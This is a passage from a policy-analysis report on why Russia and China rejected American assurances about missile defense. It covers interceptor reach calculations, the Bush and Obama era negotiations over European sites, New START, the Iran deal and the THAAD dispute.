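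*Impacts of Regional Missile Defense on U.S. and Russian Nuclear Deterrents*, a later National Academies study, gives Lewis and Postol some support. Its joint committees examined only whether an interceptor could physically reach a missile in time, not whether it would hit. To catch a missile flying from Vypolzovo to Washington, an interceptor in Poland would have to be travelling faster than 5.5 kilometers per second when its engines stopped. The committees put the speed of the Bush administration's interceptors at 5.5 to 6.0 kilometers per second, so these could have done it "at least in theory". The interceptors were slower than Postol believed, but Obering was wrong to rule out an interception as physically impossible. If the agency's slides also gave the speed when the engines stopped, their figure of 5.4 fell just below the threshold.

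An interceptor that can reach a missile may still fail to destroy it. In the article they signed with Dvorkin and others, Lewis and Postol called the agency's claim incorrect but said "with certainty" that neither the current system nor a future one could counter Russia's existing missiles, because of decoys. The agency could hardly use this argument to reassure the Russians, because a defense that decoys can defeat might also fail against Iran. It argued about speed instead, where its case was weaker, and Dvorkin and his co-authors thought this damaged the credibility of other American statements.

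President Barack Obama canceled the Polish plan in 2009 and replaced it with SM-3 interceptors on ships and on land. Russia objected most to the fastest planned version, the Block IIB, which was due in Poland around 2022. Sankaran used a computer model to calculate the lowest speed an interceptor would need to meet each missile. If the Block IIB launched at the same instant as the Russian missile, it could intercept missiles from five sites in western Russia but not from at least nine others. With a delay of more than 45 seconds, it could not intercept any of them.

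The real delay would be much longer. Drawing on work by Dean Wilkening and by Yousaf Butt and Postol, Sankaran estimated that the British radar at Fylingdales would detect a Russian missile about three minutes after launch. Two Russian generals, Viktor Yesin and Yevgeniy Savostyanov, thought a radar at Vardø in Norway could detect one after 140 seconds. Sankaran used the Russian figure, which was less favorable to his argument, and added 15 seconds to calculate an aim point. With a 155-second delay, neither the interceptors in Poland nor SM-3 Block IIA interceptors on ships in the North Sea and the Barents Sea could reach a Russian ICBM.

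Obama's defense secretary canceled the Block IIB in March 2013, and RAND (2015) found that the remaining system did not affect Russia's deterrent. Yesin and Savostyanov had already concluded in a Russian military newspaper that the European defenses would have no significant effect on Russia's land-based missile force. Russian and American specialists therefore largely agreed about the system that the United States built in Europe.

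### Why planners looked at the future system

Sankaran's result depended on slow tracking. The United States had planned satellites, the Precision Tracking Space System, that would have followed missiles much earlier in flight. He found that if the satellites had cut the delay to less than 155 seconds, Block IIB interceptors on ships in northern waters could have reached Russian ICBMs. The United States canceled the satellites too, but Russia had no guarantee that a later government would not revive them.

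A small missile defense can grow quickly once its sensors exist. Large radars and satellite networks take years to build, but a factory that already makes interceptors can keep making them. The ABM Treaty had restricted radars partly for this reason.

Lewis and Postol explained that the Czech radar's antenna, for example, would have started with about 20,000 small modules that send and receive signals, but had room for more than 300,000. Filling the antenna would have multiplied both its power and its effective area by about 17. Because those gains multiply each other, the radar could then have handled nearly 300 times as many targets. At their price of about $1,000 each, the modules would have cost roughly $300 million. Poland would already have been hosting interceptors, so adding more would have been politically easier than placing the first ten.

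American documents gave planners reason to expect the system to grow. In a December 2002 directive, Bush called the first deployment "a starting point for fielding improved and expanded missile defenses later". In 2011 the plan for Europe called for roughly 440 SM-3 interceptors on 43 ships and two land sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Technical Basis for Russian Concern over NATO Missile Defense* (2011). The United States is also developing a new homeland interceptor. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says it will make the system in Alaska and California more capable.

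Chinese experts also worried that the United States would put several kill vehicles on each interceptor. *Calculus on Missile Defense and Hypersonic Glide* (Zhao, 2017) mentions the project to do this, called the multiple kill vehicle. If each of the 44 interceptors carried five, the defender in the illustration could engage 55 warheads instead of 11 without any new silos. Chinese writers continued to discuss the project after the Pentagon had dropped it. This was partly a misperception, though the United States could also restart the project.

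For *Nuclear Dynamics in a Multipolar Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense World* (2017), Ferguson and MacDonald spoke with more than 70 experts in China, India and the United States, and with Russian specialists. They concluded that Moscow and Beijing worried less about existing American defenses than about what those defenses might become within a few years or decades. The European Leadership Network's *Obama's missile defence flexibility* described the dispute with Russia in the same way, saying that nobody thought NATO's current system was a threat and that the argument was about future defenses and future Russian forces.

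Looking that far ahead is reasonable when weapons last so long. Podvig noted that Russia could keep its missiles in service for 25 to 30 years, so an official who ordered a new one in 2007 had to guess what American defenses would look like in the 2030s. Within that missile's lifetime, the United States ordered Golden Dome, a program meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well.

A good reply to this argument is that expansion takes time and is hard to hide. Dvorkin and his colleagues pointed out that upgrading the Czech radar would have meant rebuilding almost the whole antenna, which Russia would have noticed far in advance. A country that can respond faster than the United States can build does not need to respond early. Russia and China differed greatly in how fast they could respond.

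### The answer for Russia

The interceptors could not have stopped a Russian retaliation at any time between 2001 and 2026, except perhaps after a nearly perfect American surprise attack. Dvorkin and colleagues thought that even a larger system would not change this. Podvig (2012) called the defenses "largely irrelevant" to Russia's actual security.

Several of these writers opposed the American programs, and they may have been too sure that decoys would always work. But supporters of missile defense reached a similar conclusion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Defending the Homeland*, a study for the Pentagon, judged the homeland system worthwhile against North Korea and found that it had not altered the strategic balance with Russia.

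Russia could also have kept ahead of a larger system. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that Russia could rapidly add warheads to its existing missiles. No treaty has prevented this since New START's limits stopped applying in February 2026. Russian planners had grounds to watch the American program closely, but they had time to wait to see how it developed.

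### The answer for China

China's position was much weaker. It had about 20 long-range missiles in 2001. If they carried no decoys, 44 interceptors might stop all but four or five of the 20 warheads on average, even without an American first strike (last row of the table).

A first strike would have left far fewer weapons to retaliate with. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. Lieber and Press had modeled an attack on Russia because it was the harder target, and they believed the United States was improving its counterforce weapons mainly with China in mind.

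Wu (2019), a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, said in a talk that China had put political control of its weapons ahead of their survivability and relied in part on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the resulting strategy "first strike uncertainty". It required only that an attacker could not be sure of destroying all of China's missiles, even if China was not sure that they would survive.

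Missile defense is a particular problem for this strategy. If two Chinese warheads survived and carried no decoys, four interceptors fired at each would have an 88 percent chance of stopping both. Good decoys would reduce that chance sharply, but Chinese planners would have been relying on them for much of what Russia could achieve by firing more warheads. China also had few missiles that could carry additional warheads, so it could not wait as long as Russia before responding to an expansion of the American defense.

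Zhao notes that because China borders North Korea, a defense that can intercept North Korean ICBMs may also be able to engage Chinese ones launched from northeast Asia. American officials could not solve this problem by moving interceptors, as they could in Europe.

Unlike Russia's, China's fear was therefore technically sound in the 2000s, but it has become less so as China has built more weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that China's ability to overwhelm the homeland system "appears intact" and expected it to grow. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* cites Pentagon estimates of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. Wu thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, given China's money and technology. The interceptors might have stopped a small Chinese retaliation in 2010,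 but to stop one from the arsenal China is now building, they would need a US first strike to destroy almost all of it beforehand.

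## Why did Russia reject the offers made over European missile defense?

Russian specialists could show that ten interceptors in Poland would not protect the United States from Russian retaliation, yet their government fought this plan much harder than it had fought the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. American officials went beyond the verbal assurances they had given in 2001. Between 2007 and 2013, they offered to give Russians access to the sites, to leave the system switched off and to build a wider one jointly, and they twice canceled the part that Russia disliked most. Russia accepted none of the offers and kept objecting after both cancellations.

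### Radars instead of bases

The Bush administration had discussed missile defense with Poland and the Czech Republic since at least 2004 and opened formal negotiations in early 2007. Obering, whose agency would build the sites, thought construction could begin in 2008 and the system could be working by 2011. He put the cost at $3.5 billion, all of which the United States would pay, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Europe Anti-Missile Plans Upset Russia*.

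The United States and Russia disagreed about how soon Iran might have long-range missiles. American intelligence estimated that Iran might acquire them before 2015, but Boese reported in *U.S., Russia Swap Arms Ideas* that Russia thought that threat was at least 15 years away. If Russia was right, the interceptors would have no Iranian missiles to stop for most of their first decade, and Russian officials concluded that the real target was Russia.

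Putin made a counter-offer on June 7, 2007, at a summit in Heiligendamm, Germany. He proposed that Russia and the United States watch Iran together, using an early-warning radar that Russia rented at Gabala in Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan's president had already agreed to the idea. In remarks published in the White House's *President Bush Meets with President Vladimir Putin of Russia* (2007), Putin said that a defense built this way could cover all of Europe and that Russia would then not need to aim missiles at European targets.

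He also argued that there was no hurry. Both countries would detect Iran's first test of a long-range missile at once, he said, and Iran would then need three to five years to make the missile operational. Any defense could be built in that time, so "we will never be late". The argument was reasonable, but it left little time for delays. Even the Pentagon's optimistic schedule allowed about four years from the start of formal negotiations to the first working interceptor. A government that waited for an Iranian test, and was then held up by a reluctant host country or a slow Congress, could easily have finished its defense after Iran's missile was operational.

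On July 2, at the Bush family's house in Kennebunkport, Maine, Putin added to the offer. Russia would modernize Gabala if necessary and include a newly built radar in southern Russia. Centers in Moscow and Brussels would exchange data. In return he expected the United States to place no facilities in Poland or the Czech Republic. Bush called the idea "innovative" and "strategic" but said Poland and the Czech Republic had to be "an integral part of the system", according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Remarks Following Discussions With President Vladimir V. Putin of Russia* (2007).

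Brigadier General Patrick O'Reilly, then Obering's deputy, inspected the Gabala radar in September. His agency found that it could point the Czech radar toward a target but could not track the target precisely enough to guide an interceptor, according to Arms Control Today's *No Progress on Missile Defense, Nukes*. Washington was willing to use Gabala only as a supplement. Russia refused because it had offered Gabala to make the Czech radar unnecessary.

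Putin's offer also had a political drawback for Washington, because it would have made an American defense depend on radars that Russian crews operated and could switch off in a quarrel. Bush was asking Russia to place much the same trust in a system under American control.

### The package of October 2007

Rice, by then secretary of state, and Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, flew to Moscow on October 12 with a set of proposals:

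- Each country could station personnel at the other's missile defense sites.
- The two governments would share more intelligence and assess missile threats together.
- They would link American, Russian and European defenses in a "joint regional missile defense architecture".
- The United States might delay switching on the European system until it had "definitive proof of the threat".

Gates offered Russia access to sites in the United States as well as in Europe, and wanted a similar US presence at radars in Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian officials rebuff new U.S. missile shield proposal*. Later that month, he admitted that Washington had "not fully developed" the idea of delaying activation.

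Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov welcomed the proposals but asked the United States to stop work in the meantime, including its negotiations with Poland and the Czech Republic. Rice and Gates refused, saying that the timetable depended on Iran's progress. Both governments told their experts to draw up common criteria for judging whether a missile threat existed, but they expected opposite results. Lavrov said that once the experts agreed on criteria, "it will become clear that there is no need" for the American system.

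The offer to delay activation was worth little to Russia as long as construction went on. The Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Floats “Zero Option” on Missile Defense in Europe* noted that construction would continue until 2012 or 2013 anyway. Once the radar was finished and the ten interceptors were in their silos, Washington would only have to give an order to activate them, and Russia would no longer have the years of warning that construction gives.

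### What had Rice and Gates promised?

The United States put its proposals in writing in November. On December 5 Lavrov complained of "a serious rollback from what we had been told". An American official replied that the Russians had "overly interpreted" what Rice and Gates said in October, and that both secretaries had personally approved the written text. Arms Control Today's *Europe Anti-Missile Plan Faces Hard Sell* gives both versions:

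| Issue | Lavrov's version of the October offer | The American version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The radar would stay off and the silos empty until a threat appeared | The United States might postpone activation until it had clear evidence of a threat |
| Russian personnel | Russians could stay at the sites permanently | Any visit or presence would need the host country's consent |
| Decision to activate | Russia would have a say | The two governments would compare their criteria, but neither would need the other's agreement |

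No public transcript of the October meeting shows who was right. Lavrov had a motive to exaggerate the offer, since a broken promise was easier to denounce than a modest proposal. But Gates had described an unfinished idea to an anxious audience, and his remarks about "complete transparency" could easily have suggested more than the written version contained. Shortly after the October visit, Daniel Fried, the assistant secretary of state for Europe, had stated the offer's limit plainly: "we will not ask Russia's permission to turn [the system] on".

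The disagreement in the last row of the table, over who controls the decision to fire, was the hardest to resolve. An interceptor that needs a second government's approval may fire too late, so no American president was likely to accept that condition. But without a say in the decision, Russia would only have been watching a system that Washington ran alone. Lavrov said the Americans wanted Russian help with their own plan rather than real cooperation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign minister*.

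Rice and Gates returned to Moscow in March 2008. The Japan Times Weekly (2008) quoted Gates as saying, "We've leaned very far forward in this in an effort to provide reassurance". Lavrov agreed to study the latest proposals but said the best solution was to scrap the plan.

### The bargain at Sochi

Bush and Putin met for the last time as presidents on April 6, 2008, at Sochi. In the White House's *U.S.-Russia Strategic Framework Declaration* (2008), the two governments recorded that Russia still did not agree with the decision to build the sites. They added that Russia appreciated the American measures, which, "if agreed and implemented", would be "important and useful in assuaging Russian concerns". They also expressed interest in a joint system in which Russia, the United States and Europe would be "equal partners".

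Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, told reporters on the flight home that Russia had for the first time accepted that these measures "would" assuage its concerns. That overstated the text, since a measure can help ease a concern without removing it. At the press conference, Putin had said that Russia's "fundamental attitude" to the American plans had not changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Putin sees dispute, Bush a ‘breakthrough’* reported that Bush's aides were unhappy with the coverage and spoke to the press four times during the flight.

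The two presidents were far apart in their private meeting, according to an American record that the National Security Archive obtained in 2025. White House staff compiled the record, the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2008), from notes and memory, so its wording is approximate. In it, Putin said Russia needed to see "what's going on in those sites every day and every moment". His main question was whether Russian experts would have full access or would sit in an embassy and ask permission for occasional visits.

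Bush thought Russia misunderstood the system and that openness would correct the mistake. He said the defense could not stop more than one or two missiles, and "You have a lot more than that". He wanted to "calm your experts down by showing them the truth".

Putin answered that his military had told him the Americans would build an "umbrella" and then feel "invincible". Russia could copy the umbrella, but it would be cheaper to build new weapons to overwhelm it. His officers were already bringing him proposals for such weapons, which he called "very barbaric". He said the only alternative to this kind of arms race was for the two countries to cooperate on defense.

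Permanent inspectors would have eased that fear somewhat, because they could have counted the interceptors, checked where the radar pointed and warned Moscow early if the United States began to expand the site. But they could not have stopped an expansion, and Bush was not offering a treaty that would. Arms Control Today's *Bush, Putin Leave Arms Disputes Unsettled* reported that Washington had also promised to limit the systems it deployed in Europe, but the details were secret and the promise never became binding.

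Bush had nine months left in office and knew that his promises might not outlast his presidency. He told Putin that he was worried about "the next ones who will come to power" and that the declaration would give a future American president a reason to work with Russia. When a reporter suggested that he and Putin were leaving the problem to their successors, Bush said he did not appreciate the remark.

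Putin set out his terms publicly in the White House's *President Bush Participates in Joint Press Availability with President Putin of Russia* (2008). He said the best guarantee would be a global defense that both countries managed, with "equal democratic access". If that was impossible, Russia wanted its own experts stationed permanently at the Polish and Czech sites. Washington had ruled out shared control, so only the proposal to station experts remained.

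### Whose bases were they?

The United States could not by itself grant Russia permanent access to the bases, because they would stand in Poland and the Czech Republic. The last Soviet troops had left Czechoslovakia in 1991, and the last Russian troops had left Poland in 1993. Both governments made clear they would not tolerate a permanent Russian presence at a military site. Putin told Bush that he had spoken to the Czechs and Poles himself and that monitoring would not infringe their sovereignty, but they disagreed.

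American officials looked for a compromise. *Press Briefing by the National Security Advisor, Stephen Hadley* (2008) describes technical measures that would let Russia confirm that the radar faced south rather than east or north. Russian liaison officers, formally attached to their embassies, could work at the sites. Russia would have to give similar access in return, and Prague and Warsaw would have to approve everything. Putin had privately criticized a similar arrangement on the morning of the briefing, although the exact terms of access were still open.

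Russian threats made the host governments harder to persuade. *U.S. Edges Closer to Europe Anti-Missile Deals*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Moscow's warning that it would aim missiles at the bases made Poland more interested in getting new US air defenses. Polish leaders were also uneasy about the project. Radek Sikorski, who became foreign minister later that year, warned in March 2007 that it might "deepen Russian paranoia". Polish leaders urged Washington to reassure Moscow, but they would not let Russian officers live on a Polish base for that purpose.

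The Czech government signed its agreement with the United States in July 2008. Poland signed in August, days after Russia's war with Georgia. By then there was almost no chance that Poland would admit Russian inspectors.

Moscow then asked for more. In October 2008 Lavrov was still saying that Russia needed to know where the radar was pointing and what was happening at the Polish base. In November his deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia wanted a joint assessment of Iran, a system that included the radars at Gabala and Armavir in southern Russia, and an agreed method of making decisions. "That would satisfy us. Anything else would not", he said, according to WPS's *Latest developments in missile defense talks with the United States*, a digest of the Russian press.

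Russia had a reason to wait for Obama, who had just won the presidential election. Dmitry Medvedev, who had succeeded Putin as president in May, threatened to put short-range Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory next to Poland. He then offered to drop the plan if the United States dropped its missile defense plan in Europe. Gates, who would stay on under Obama, rejected the trade and called the threat "hardly the welcome a new American administration deserves", according to RIA Novosti's *U.S. rejects Russia's offer to scrap missile plans* (2008).

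Bush's negotiators made a last attempt in Moscow on December 15. John Rood, who led them, found the Russians less flexible than before and thought they meant to "test the mettle of the new administration". Ryabkov blamed the Americans for going back on their offers. Boese reported in *Test Hit, Diplomatic Flop for U.S. Missile Defense* that more than a year after Rice and Gates first visited Moscow, the two sides were still arguing about whether Rice and Gates had offered a permanent Russian presence.

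### Obama's redesign

Waiting seemed to benefit Russia. On September 17, 2009, Obama canceled the interceptors in Poland and the radar in the Czech Republic. His administration said that Iran was developing short- and medium-range missiles faster than expected and long-range ones more slowly. The American estimate of when Iran might have an ICBM had moved closer to the Russian one.

The new plan, the European Phased Adaptive Approach, had four stages. The United States would begin with SM-3 interceptors on ships, add land sites in Romania and Poland, and introduce faster interceptors as they became available. Putin, then prime minister, praised Obama's decision.

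Critics at home accused Obama of abandoning two allies to please Moscow, so he and his officials insisted that they had changed the plan because of Iran and the available technology. This weakened the decision as an assurance, because they could not also tell Russia that they had made a concession and would keep to it. By their account, the United States had dropped the long-range interceptors because of a new estimate of Iran, so it could bring them back if that estimate changed. The last interceptor in the new plan, the Block IIB, would be fast enough to revive Russian fears about ICBMs, and the plan set no limit on the number of interceptors.

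### What New START settled

Russia next tried to include missile defense in a treaty. Obama and Medvedev signed New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in Prague on April 8, 2010. According to *Diverging Objectives* (Russell, 2021), a study from the US Air Force's staff college, the negotiators reached a final agreement only after they added a reference to the "interrelationship between strategic offensive arms and strategic defensive arms".

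The two governments also agreed in the preamble that this relationship would matter more as nuclear arsenals shrank, and that current defenses did not undermine either side's offensive forces. Russia thus won recognition of the principle behind the ABM Treaty. The United States could cite the preamble as proof that its existing system was harmless, but the word "current" meant that Russia conceded nothing about later ones. The treaty's main restriction on defenses was a ban on converting launchers for ICBMs or submarine-launched missiles to hold interceptors, which the Pentagon did not plan to do.

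Each government then issued a statement that did not bind the other. Russia declared that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defenses in quality or quantity, and that such a buildup could justify withdrawal. The United States replied that its defenses were not meant to affect the balance with Russia, and that it would keep improving and deploying them against limited attacks. The two presidents had signed the treaty while openly disagreeing about whether it depended on the United States limiting its missile defenses.

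Many Republicans in the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, feared that even the preamble would give Russia a way to restrict American defenses. Senator John McCain proposed deleting its language on offense and defense, but lost by 59 votes to 37. To reassure the doubters, Obama wrote to Senate leaders that he intended to complete all four stages of the European plan, including the Block IIB. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and stated that the preamble placed no legal limit on missile defense.

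To get the Senate to approve a treaty that hardly restricted missile defenses, Obama had to promise it the interceptor that Russia feared most. A second treaty that did restrict them had no realistic chance of getting the 67 votes it needed.

### The demand for a legal guarantee

NATO adopted missile defense of its European territory as a common mission at a summit in Lisbon in November 2010. Medvedev proposed a "sectoral" defense there, in which Russia would shoot down missiles crossing its part of the continent and NATO would cover the rest. NATO preferred two separate systems that exchanged data, because its members, several of which had once been under Soviet control, would not leave part of their defense to Russia.

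Russia then asked for a legally binding guarantee that the system would not be used against its nuclear forces. A promise alone would not have restricted the system, so Russian officials wanted the guarantee to include technical criteria that Russia could check against what the United States built, such as the number, speed and location of the interceptors and the reach of the radars. With these criteria, the guarantee would in effect have been a smaller version of the ABM Treaty.

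Apart from the question of votes, the United States objected to such a limit because Iran and North Korea were free to build as many missiles as they liked, and an agreement with Russia that fixed the number and speed of interceptors would have kept it from responding. A generous ceiling or a review clause could have allowed for this, but Clinton's draft of 2000 had contained a review clause, and Russia had rejected it.

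In 2011 the United States again offered openness when its Missile Defense Agency invited Russia to measure a test of the SM-3 interceptor with its own sensors. Russia did not accept. The test would have shown that interceptor's speed, but the dispute was about faster ones planned for later. At a summit in Chicago in May 2012, NATO's leaders gave Russia the kind of assurance it had been hearing since 2001, declaring that their missile defense was not directed against Russia and would not undermine its deterrent.

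Russell cites a 2014 study by Keir Giles and Andrew Monaghan, who found that changes in American policy had strengthened Russia's distrust of nonbinding declarations. The changes sometimes favored Russia, as in 2009, but each one also reminded Russia that the United States could change its policy without consulting it.

Medvedev had meanwhile returned to threats, saying in November 2011 that Russia might deploy Iskanders in Kaliningrad after all and could leave New START. In March 2012 an open microphone in Seoul picked up Obama telling Medvedev that he would have "more flexibility" on missile defense after the American election. Republicans took the remark as evidence of a secret concession, which made it harder for Obama to offer a real one.

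### The interceptor that disappeared

On March 15, 2013, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel canceled the Block IIB interceptor. If Russia had objected only to that interceptor, the dispute should have eased.

Ryabkov, however, said that Russia did not regard the decision as a concession and that its objections remained. He had some grounds for this, since Hagel attributed the cancellation to the program's delays and the threat from North Korea, and ordered 14 more interceptors for Alaska in the same announcement. Hagel also did not promise Russia that the Block IIB or something like it would not return.

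Still, Moscow's response made restraint harder for officials in Washington to defend. The United States had dropped what Russia complained about in 2009 and again in 2013, and had gained little lasting benefit. Russia could have welcomed the 2013 cancellation and asked the United States to make it permanent. Instead, it kept demanding the full guarantee, which gave American critics reason to believe that no change to the system would ever be enough and left it unclear whether Russia's fears were sincere.

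The talks did not recover. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014, and NATO suspended practical cooperation with Moscow that April.

### The Iran deal as a test

In Prague in April 2009, Obama gave Russia another way to judge American intentions. He said that the United States would go ahead with a European missile defense as long as the threat from Iran persisted, and that the main reason for building it would disappear if the threat ended.

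On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China and three European powers to restrict its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. That same day, Lavrov reminded reporters of the Prague speech. The Romanian site still became operational in May 2016, and work began on the Polish one that month. Russian officials took this as confirmation that Iran had been a pretext.

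American and NATO officials replied that the agreement covered Iran's nuclear program but not its missiles, which Iran was still building and testing. The UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal only called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. Obama had spoken in Prague of Iran's missiles as well as its nuclear activities, so his condition was broader than Lavrov suggested.

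Both sides could find support in the earlier talks. At Sochi Bush had told Putin that the system was for "some nut" in the Middle East who might get "a missile with a nuclear weapon". If that was the danger, a deal that kept Iran from building a nuclear weapon removed much of it, and the United States could at least have postponed the Polish site while it saw whether Iran complied. But missiles with ordinary explosives can also kill people and damage bases, and the deal's main limits would expire over time. In April 2024 American destroyers fired SM-3s at Iranian missiles heading for Israel, so the threat the officials cited in 2015 was real.

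The deal was therefore a poor test of whether the system was secretly meant for Russia, since a government worried only about Iran might also have kept building. Obama's condition troubled Moscow because it let Washington alone decide when the Iranian threat had ended. In 2007, Rice and Gates had likewise refused to let Russia help decide whether a threat existed.

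## Why did China reject American assurances?

Chinese experts followed the American talks with Russia and concluded that if a nuclear power as strong as Russia could not get Washington to limit its missile defenses, China had little hope of doing so. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy specialist, describes this view in the Carnegie Endowment's *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020). He thinks it was wrong, because Obama's changes to the European plan were partly meant to meet Russian concerns. But because Russia kept complaining, some American officials doubted that similar restraint would reassure China.

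China was also in a weaker position than Russia. Even in 2020, after years of modernization, only about 116 of its land- and sea-based missiles could reach the American homeland. It had about 320 warheads in all, against some 3,800 in the active American arsenal.

China had no arms control treaty with the United States and little experience of official talks on missile defense, so it had to rely on what American officials said their policy was. Russia, by contrast, had a long history of arms control with Washington. In the 1990s the two governments reached an initial agreement on which slow interceptors counted as regional defenses.

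### The statement Washington would not make

Chinese experts wanted the United States to start by acknowledging mutual vulnerability with China. According to Zhao and Stefanovich, Beijing has traditionally preferred to build trust with a political commitment first and technical measures later. By acknowledging mutual vulnerability, Washington would have signaled that it accepted China's ability to retaliate and would not try to remove it with missile defenses or other weapons.

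American governments were reluctant to say publicly that China could destroy American cities, partly because of their allies. The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. If a president acknowledged the danger to American cities, Japan's leaders might doubt that he would risk those cities to protect theirs. Some allies also feared that China would be more willing to start a conventional war if it believed its nuclear weapons would keep the United States out.

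NATO's experience suggests that these fears were exaggerated. European allies knew for decades that Soviet missiles could destroy the United States, and American officials said so openly, but the alliance survived. But nobody doubted that the Soviet Union could retaliate, whereas Wu's calculations suggest that China still could not be sure of doing so in 2010. If Washington had acknowledged mutual vulnerability then, it would have been promising to leave China a capability that China had not yet secured.

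Washington also had a bargaining reason to withhold the acknowledgment. China does not publish the size of its arsenal, and an American negotiator could reasonably want some openness or a limit on new weapons in return. Zhao and Stefanovich similarly think Washington might agree to discuss the defenses themselves only if Beijing were ready to limit its nuclear buildup. But Chinese experts wanted the acknowledgment before serious talks, and Washington could bargain with it only by holding it back until the talks had produced something.

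As a compromise, the Obama administration promised to maintain "strategic stability" with China but avoided the words "mutual vulnerability". The promise mattered to Beijing and gave the two governments a framework for discussing missile defense, but it did not remove Chinese suspicion. Many Chinese experts already believed that the United States had long wanted to neutralize China's deterrent, and Washington's refusal to use the stronger phrase fitted that belief.

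### Did restraint come from choice or from cost?

American policy statements were not always consistent. In its 2019 Missile Defense Review, the Pentagon said that homeland missile defense was for rogue states and that the United States relied on nuclear deterrence against Russian and Chinese ICBMs. But it also said it would defend the country, "to the extent feasible", against missiles "from any source", and it rejected any limit on the defenses it needed. When President Donald Trump presented the review, he said the goal was to destroy any missile launched at the United States "anywhere, anytime, anyplace".

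These positions are more compatible than they look. Any government would fire at a Chinese missile heading for one of its cities, and it can say so without planning a defense large enough to stop China's whole arsenal. Trump's remark is harder to reconcile with the review. Zhao and Stefanovich say it seemed improvised, but most Chinese experts assumed he was reading a prepared speech. They suspected the review was a politically acceptable version of a more ambitious policy.

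Chinese experts also doubted that American restraint was voluntary. In 2010 the Obama administration said that the homeland defenses were too small to handle a large Russian or Chinese attack. American officials meant this as reassurance, but Chinese experts took it as an admission that the technology was too expensive or not yet good enough. According to Zhao, hardly any of them doubted that the United States would build an effective defense against China if it could. In 2017 Wu predicted that Washington would use North Korea as an excuse to develop the technology quietly, and then expand the system to neutralize Chinese and perhaps Russian retaliation.

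The Chinese experts had found a real weakness in the American argument. Washington had tried to reassure Russia in the same way, by stressing how little the Polish interceptors could do. An assurance based on a system's current limits lasts only until engineers build faster interceptors or Congress pays for more of them, and a rival cannot learn from it what the United States would do then.

But their theory was also very hard to disprove. They could attribute American restraint to a lack of means and treat any expansion of defenses as a sign of the real purpose. Only a binding limit would have counted as evidence against them, and Washington refused to accept one. Golden Dome, ordered in 2025, later supported their prediction about where American policy might go, but it does not prove what officials intended in 2010.

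### Weaknesses in the Chinese case

Zhao is just as critical of Chinese thinking. He found no sign that Beijing had decided how many warheads it needed to deliver to deter an attack. Mao Zedong reportedly said in the 1960s that a handful of bombs, even six, would be enough. Some Chinese scholars now think one is enough, while others say at least ten. Without such a number, no one can work out how many interceptors would undermine China's deterrent.

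China's confidence in its deterrent also failed to grow with its arsenal. In the mid-1980s, China had about 240 nuclear weapons against more than 23,000 American ones, and its leaders thought their deterrent was effective. By 2020, the ratio had improved greatly and Chinese missiles were far better, but Chinese experts were no less worried. Missile defense and more accurate American weapons explain part of this. Another reason may be that China, now richer and regarding itself as a great power, no longer accepts an uncertain ability to retaliate.

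Chinese experts mostly assumed that the United States would launch a massive first strike and China would fire everything it had left. Zhao thinks they neglected limited retaliation, where interceptors could matter more. If China answered a small American nuclear strike with five missiles and held back the rest to discourage further attacks, the United States could fire all 44 of its interceptors at those five. A Chinese leader who expected this might feel pressure to launch a much larger attack instead. This was a stronger argument against the American system than many that Chinese experts made.

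Some of the Chinese specialists' technical claims were wrong or doubtful. For example, they argued that ships in the western Pacific could use the SM-3 Block IIA to intercept ICBMs early in flight. Sankaran's modeling, which Zhao and Stefanovich cite, contradicts this. He assumed that the interceptor had a top speed of 4.5 kilometers per second and found that, even from a ship off the Chinese coast, it could not reach an ICBM flying from a known Chinese site to the United States while the missile was still climbing. The ships would have to wait near the American coast and intercept the missiles on their way down. China could see the ships gathering there, and the US Navy would have fewer ships for other work.

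Beijing was also worried about its conventional missiles, and it mixed this objection with its nuclear ones. China had more than 1,000 conventional missiles for use against targets such as Taiwan and American bases in Asia, and the United States openly said its regional defenses were meant to stop such weapons. No assurance about China's nuclear deterrent could settle that dispute. The two problems also overlap because a defense that could stop hundreds of conventional missiles could also stop a few nuclear ones aimed at the same bases.

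Other Chinese complaints concerned alliances. Zou Zhibo of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought the defenses had serious technical weaknesses and warned his colleagues not to overestimate them, but he worried about the American strategy behind them. Many Chinese experts feared that shared radars and command systems would turn the separate American alliances with Japan and South Korea into a three-way alliance. Washington could have offered to move a radar or limit its range, but it was not going to weaken its alliances to reassure China.

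### The THAAD dispute in South Korea

China raised these objections together in a dispute over a single American Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) battery in South Korea. THAAD shoots down short- to intermediate-range missiles as they descend toward their targets, and each battery has a powerful radar, the AN/TPY-2. Before 2016 South Korea had reassured China with what the Jamestown Foundation's *Back to Normal?* calls "Three No's": there had been no request for THAAD, no consultation about it and no decision.

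That assurance did not last. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in January 2016 and launched a long-range rocket in February, South Korea began formal talks with the United States about hosting a battery. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that month that China was owed "a convincing explanation" and that he did not think this was "too much to ask", according to The Washington Times (2016).

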